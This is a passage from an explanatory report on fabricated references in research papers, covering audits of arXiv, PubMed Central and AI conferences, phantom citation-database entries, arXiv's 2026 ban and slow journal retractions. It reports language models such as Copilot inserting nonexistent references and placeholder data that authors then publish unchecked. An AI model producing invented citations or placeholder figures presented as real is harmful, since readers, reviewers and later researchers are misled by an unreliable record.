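Suppose 100 of every 10,000 references failed to match in 2022 and 140 failed in 2025. The estimate for 2025 is 40 invented references per 10,000, or 0.4%, but it doesn't show which of the 140 are invented. Any one unmatched reference has only about a 29% chance (40/140) of being invented, so the method can't justify accusing a particular author. Epidemiologists estimate deaths from a heat wave in much the same way, without knowing which of the people who died would have lived in cooler weather.

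| Collection | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Peer-reviewed articles account for almost two thirds of the August total, because PubMed Central is so large.

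The estimate assumes that the ordinary error rate would have stayed the same without language models. If authors had started citing more works that the databases don't cover, for example, that would explain some of the excess. Language models are still the most likely explanation for most of it. Across arXiv subfields, the rate of invented references rose with the estimated use of AI in writing (r = 0.441), and the same pattern held across individual papers.

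The invented references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. A paper with one false reference among forty looks normal, so a reviewer has little reason to check the list.

### A second audit with a much lower count

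In May 2026, *The Lancet* published another audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, of nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers that cited a nonexistent work rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Both audits found the sharpest increase from mid-2024.

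They disagree about the level. The news site The Decoder reports that Topaz's team checked 97.1 million references, or about 39 per paper. Topaz told the journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the rate had reached 56.9 invented references per 10,000 papers by early 2026. As a share of references, that is

56.9 / (10,000 × 39) ≈ 0.015%.

The estimate by Zhao and colleagues for the same archive, several months earlier, is about 18 times as high.

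Much of the gap probably comes from what each audit counts. Topaz's team used a language model to separate fabrications from typing errors and shortened titles, had people check a sample of the results, and put the system's accuracy at 91%. Such a strict filter can discard some fabrications. Zhao and colleagues count everything above the old error rate, which could include real works whose titles a model has reworded beyond recognition. The evidence that fabricated references are increasing is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how common they are.

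### Audits of computer science conferences

Conference papers are few enough for people to check every suspicious reference. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers from one of the main machine learning conferences. They work for GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. Their program flagged any reference it couldn't find online, and a person then checked each one. The published list has 100 references from just over 50 papers.

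GPTZero's broad definition includes real works cited with false details, such as an existing article on web agents that one paper credited to "John Doe and Jane Smith". Under the definitions used here, that reference is altered rather than invented. After the list appeared, one research team explained that a mistake had occurred in generating a reference and supplied the real work they had meant to cite. The Decoder reports that GPTZero was using the audit to promote its new reference checker.

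Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), who have no such product to sell, examined 17,842 papers from three language processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in *HalluCitation Matters*. Their software flagged a reference if no title in several databases was at least 90% similar to the cited title. They then checked all 2,950 papers with a flagged reference by hand and judged that only 295 (10%) contained a hallucinated one.

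Papers with more flagged references were more likely to contain a hallucinated one. The share was 5% for papers with one flag and 61% for papers with four, and all ten papers with nine or more flags had at least one hallucinated reference. An editor could check the papers with the most flags first, but ignoring those with one or two flags would miss two thirds of the confirmed cases.

In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) compared four high-performance computing conferences before and after chatbots arrived. They accepted only exact title matches, which left five to ten references per paper to check by hand. They ignored small errors but counted reworded titles. All four conferences required authors to disclose AI use, but no author disclosed using it for references.

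| Audit | Papers | Papers with at least one confirmed case |
|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS, 2025 | About 1% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language conferences, 2024 | 0.3% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language conferences, 2025 | 2.6% |
| Bienz and colleagues | Four computing conferences, 2021 | None |
| Bienz and colleagues | Four computing conferences, 2025 | 3.7% |

People confirmed the cases, so false alarms should have little effect on these figures. The checks for missed cases were weaker. For example, Sakai and colleagues searched only for references that mentioned arXiv or one of the conferences in their field, and they regard their count as a minimum.

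The highest rate comes from papers still under review. Bienz and colleagues cite an investigation that found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of 300 papers (20%) submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference. GPTZero separately reported more than 50 invented references in ICLR submissions, and three to five reviewers had missed each one. The 20% rate can't be compared directly with the 1% rate for NeurIPS to estimate the effect of peer review, because the conferences and methods differed.

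### What moderation and peer review let through

Moderators at arXiv decide whether a submission is suitable for the server, but they don't review it as a journal would. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators don't routinely check reference lists, so they probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults. But accepted papers are far more numerous, and 78.8% of all nonexistent references were in papers that passed moderation.

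To see what journals catch, the researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and checked their published versions. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the preprints' invented references. This figure excludes preprints that journals rejected, so it doesn't measure everything that peer review stops. It also doesn't show whether a reviewer, an editor or the authors removed the other 14.7%.

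A journal's reputation offers limited protection against fabricated references. In PubMed Central, the most influential tenth of journals had markedly lower rates than the rest, and the least influential tenth had higher rates. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

Careful authors miss false references too. Topaz told 林 that the idea for the *Lancet* audit came from a commentary he had polished with a chatbot. He knew that chatbots invent references and had checked the list, but over several revisions he overlooked a false one that the chatbot had inserted. The journal's editor noticed it.

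### Phantom entries in citation databases

Google Scholar can list a work because other papers cite it, even if the work can't be found. An invented reference can therefore get its own database entry. Zhao and colleagues found that these phantom entries have multiplied since 2024 in all four of their collections.

This undermines the simplest way to check a reference, which is to search for its title. A reader who does so will find an entry with the expected authors and year, and may stop there. Software can make the same mistake. In their final step, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing a work with that title. This rule keeps real but obscure works from being counted as fabricated, but it could also accept an invented reference that enough authors had copied. Their estimate may therefore miss the fabricated references that have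 spread furthest.

Phantom entries also make repetition a less reliable sign that a reference is real. In the prompted experiments, a reference that appeared repeatedly was usually real, but that will be less true if authors and search tools copy the same phantom entry.

According to Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, dedicated academic search tools almost never invent references, but they can reproduce errors from the index they search. An index entry for a paper that does not exist could presumably reach users in the same way.

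Finding a paper's full text doesn't always show that the reference is genuine. Bienz and colleagues traced one suspicious title to ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload papers. Someone had uploaded it on the day of the submission deadline for the conference paper that cited it. The uploaded paper consisted largely of bulleted lists and had empty figures, and the same profile has since added 40 similar papers. It is safer to look up the cited pages in the journal or conference volume itself, as Bienz and colleagues did for difficult cases.

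A phantom entry can also mislead an author who never used a language model. Sakai and colleagues therefore argue that an invented reference alone should not lead to an immediate penalty.

### The rules in 2026

arXiv has taken a stricter line. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. As 404 Media reported, the evidence can be an invented reference or a leftover comment from the model, such as a note that the data in a table are only illustrative and that the author should fill in the real numbers.

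arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained how the ban works to the physics magazine CERN Courier (2026). A detection algorithm looks for suspect papers, and readers can report those it misses. After the one-year ban, an author can ask to return, but in some cases may at first submit only work that has passed peer review elsewhere. This restriction typically ends after three such papers. Sigurðsson described the ban as enforcement of existing standards and expects detection tools to go out of date quickly as models and users adapt. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

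arXiv now also limits each author to two new submissions a month, which may give moderators more time per paper. But it treats every paper it has announced as part of the permanent record. It may withdraw a paper that breaks the rules or add a comment to its listing, but it considers requests to remove one only if the submitter had no legal right to post it.

NeurIPS and ICLR regard invented references as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance, according to Shmatko and colleagues, whose company was also working with ICLR to screen future submissions.

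*The Lancet* screens new manuscripts for references it can't verify. Its deputy editor Sabine Kleinert told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that the journal rejects papers with inappropriate hallucinated references, even ones it had initially accepted. She also warned that current tools don't always detect realistic ones, and called for publishers to agree on how to handle such cases. The *Science* journals also use automated checks, and a spokesperson said the journals had found no invented references in their published papers.

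No one seems to have measured whether these rules work. Bienz and colleagues expect wholly invented references to disappear as models improve, since they couldn't get ChatGPT 5 to produce one. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested in a late November headline that they "may be a thing of the past". But the *Lancet* audit found its highest rate in early 2026, when its data end. Manuscripts can take months to appear in print, so papers written with better models may only now be reaching the databases.

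### How often journals correct the record

Journals rarely correct invented references. Topaz's team found them in 2,810 papers, and 98.4% of those papers had received neither a correction nor a retraction when the team checked. Journals had acted on only about 45. Many of the papers were recent, so journals may still act on more of them.

Response times vary considerably among the cases that reach the news. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes the first three cases in the table. The others come from two 2026 Retraction Watch articles, *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* and *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference*.

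| Journal | Published | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *China Population and Development Studies* | October 2025 | Retraction in December 2025 |
| *Journal of Medical Ethics* | September 2025 | Retraction in May 2026 |
| *PNAS* | September 2025 | Retraction in July 2026 |
| *Journal of Further and Higher Education* | May 2026 | Retraction by November 2026 |
| *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* | November 2025 | No change by November 2026 |

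The *DARU* article criticized websites where readers comment on published papers. Commenters on one of those sites soon pointed out that five of the article's references don't appear to exist. Another false reference credited a cofounder of Retraction Watch with an article in *Nature*. The education journal's article was an editorial by its editors, who couldn't explain how the false references got in.

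We can learn the most about causes from the *PNAS* commentary. Its authors asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed serial numbers into formatted references and didn't check the result. Most of the dozen or so references can't be found in public databases. The authors may well have started with real papers, in which case Copilot introduced the errors while formatting a correct list. An invented reference is good evidence that nobody checked the list, but it doesn't prove that the authors made up the rest of the paper.

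### Numbers have no index

A checker can look up a reference's title in a database, but no comparable database of true numbers exists. Zhao and colleagues make this point about factual claims in policy memos and clinical notes, and it applies equally to confidence intervals. To verify a paper's own results, a checker needs the underlying data, which may not be public.

The 85.3% persistence rate is for references and shouldn't be applied to numbers. Reviewers missed most of the fabricated references that a search could have exposed, and they may miss even more false numbers, which usually take longer to check. But they probably read a paper's main results more closely than its reference list.

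Nuijten and colleagues found inconsistent p-values in psychology articles published before chatbots, so wrong statistics certainly survive peer review. Nobody knows how many false statistics language models have added since then. The arXiv announcement suggests that some authors submit tables with a model's placeholder data, but nobody seems to have counted such papers, and GPTZero's audit covered only references.

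Researchers could adapt the method of Zhao and colleagues by recomputing p-values in articles from before and after 2023 to see whether the share of inconsistent ones has risen. This would miss invented numbers that are consistent with each other. The ordinary error rate is also far higher for p-values, at nearly 10%, than for references, so a shift in how authors report statistics could easily hide a small rise caused by fabrication, or be mistaken for one.

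There seems to be no documented case of a model-invented number entering a published meta-analysis. The *Lancet* audit found more invented references in review articles than in other papers (16.7 per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6). Review articles have longer reference lists, which may explain much of the difference. An invented study is also unlikely to affect a pooled estimate, because reviewers normally need the full text to extract its results.

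That obstacle doesn't apply to a false number attached to a real study. The number could change a pooled result, as the imaginary trial's invented interval did, and a later reader could find the error only by extracting the study's results again.
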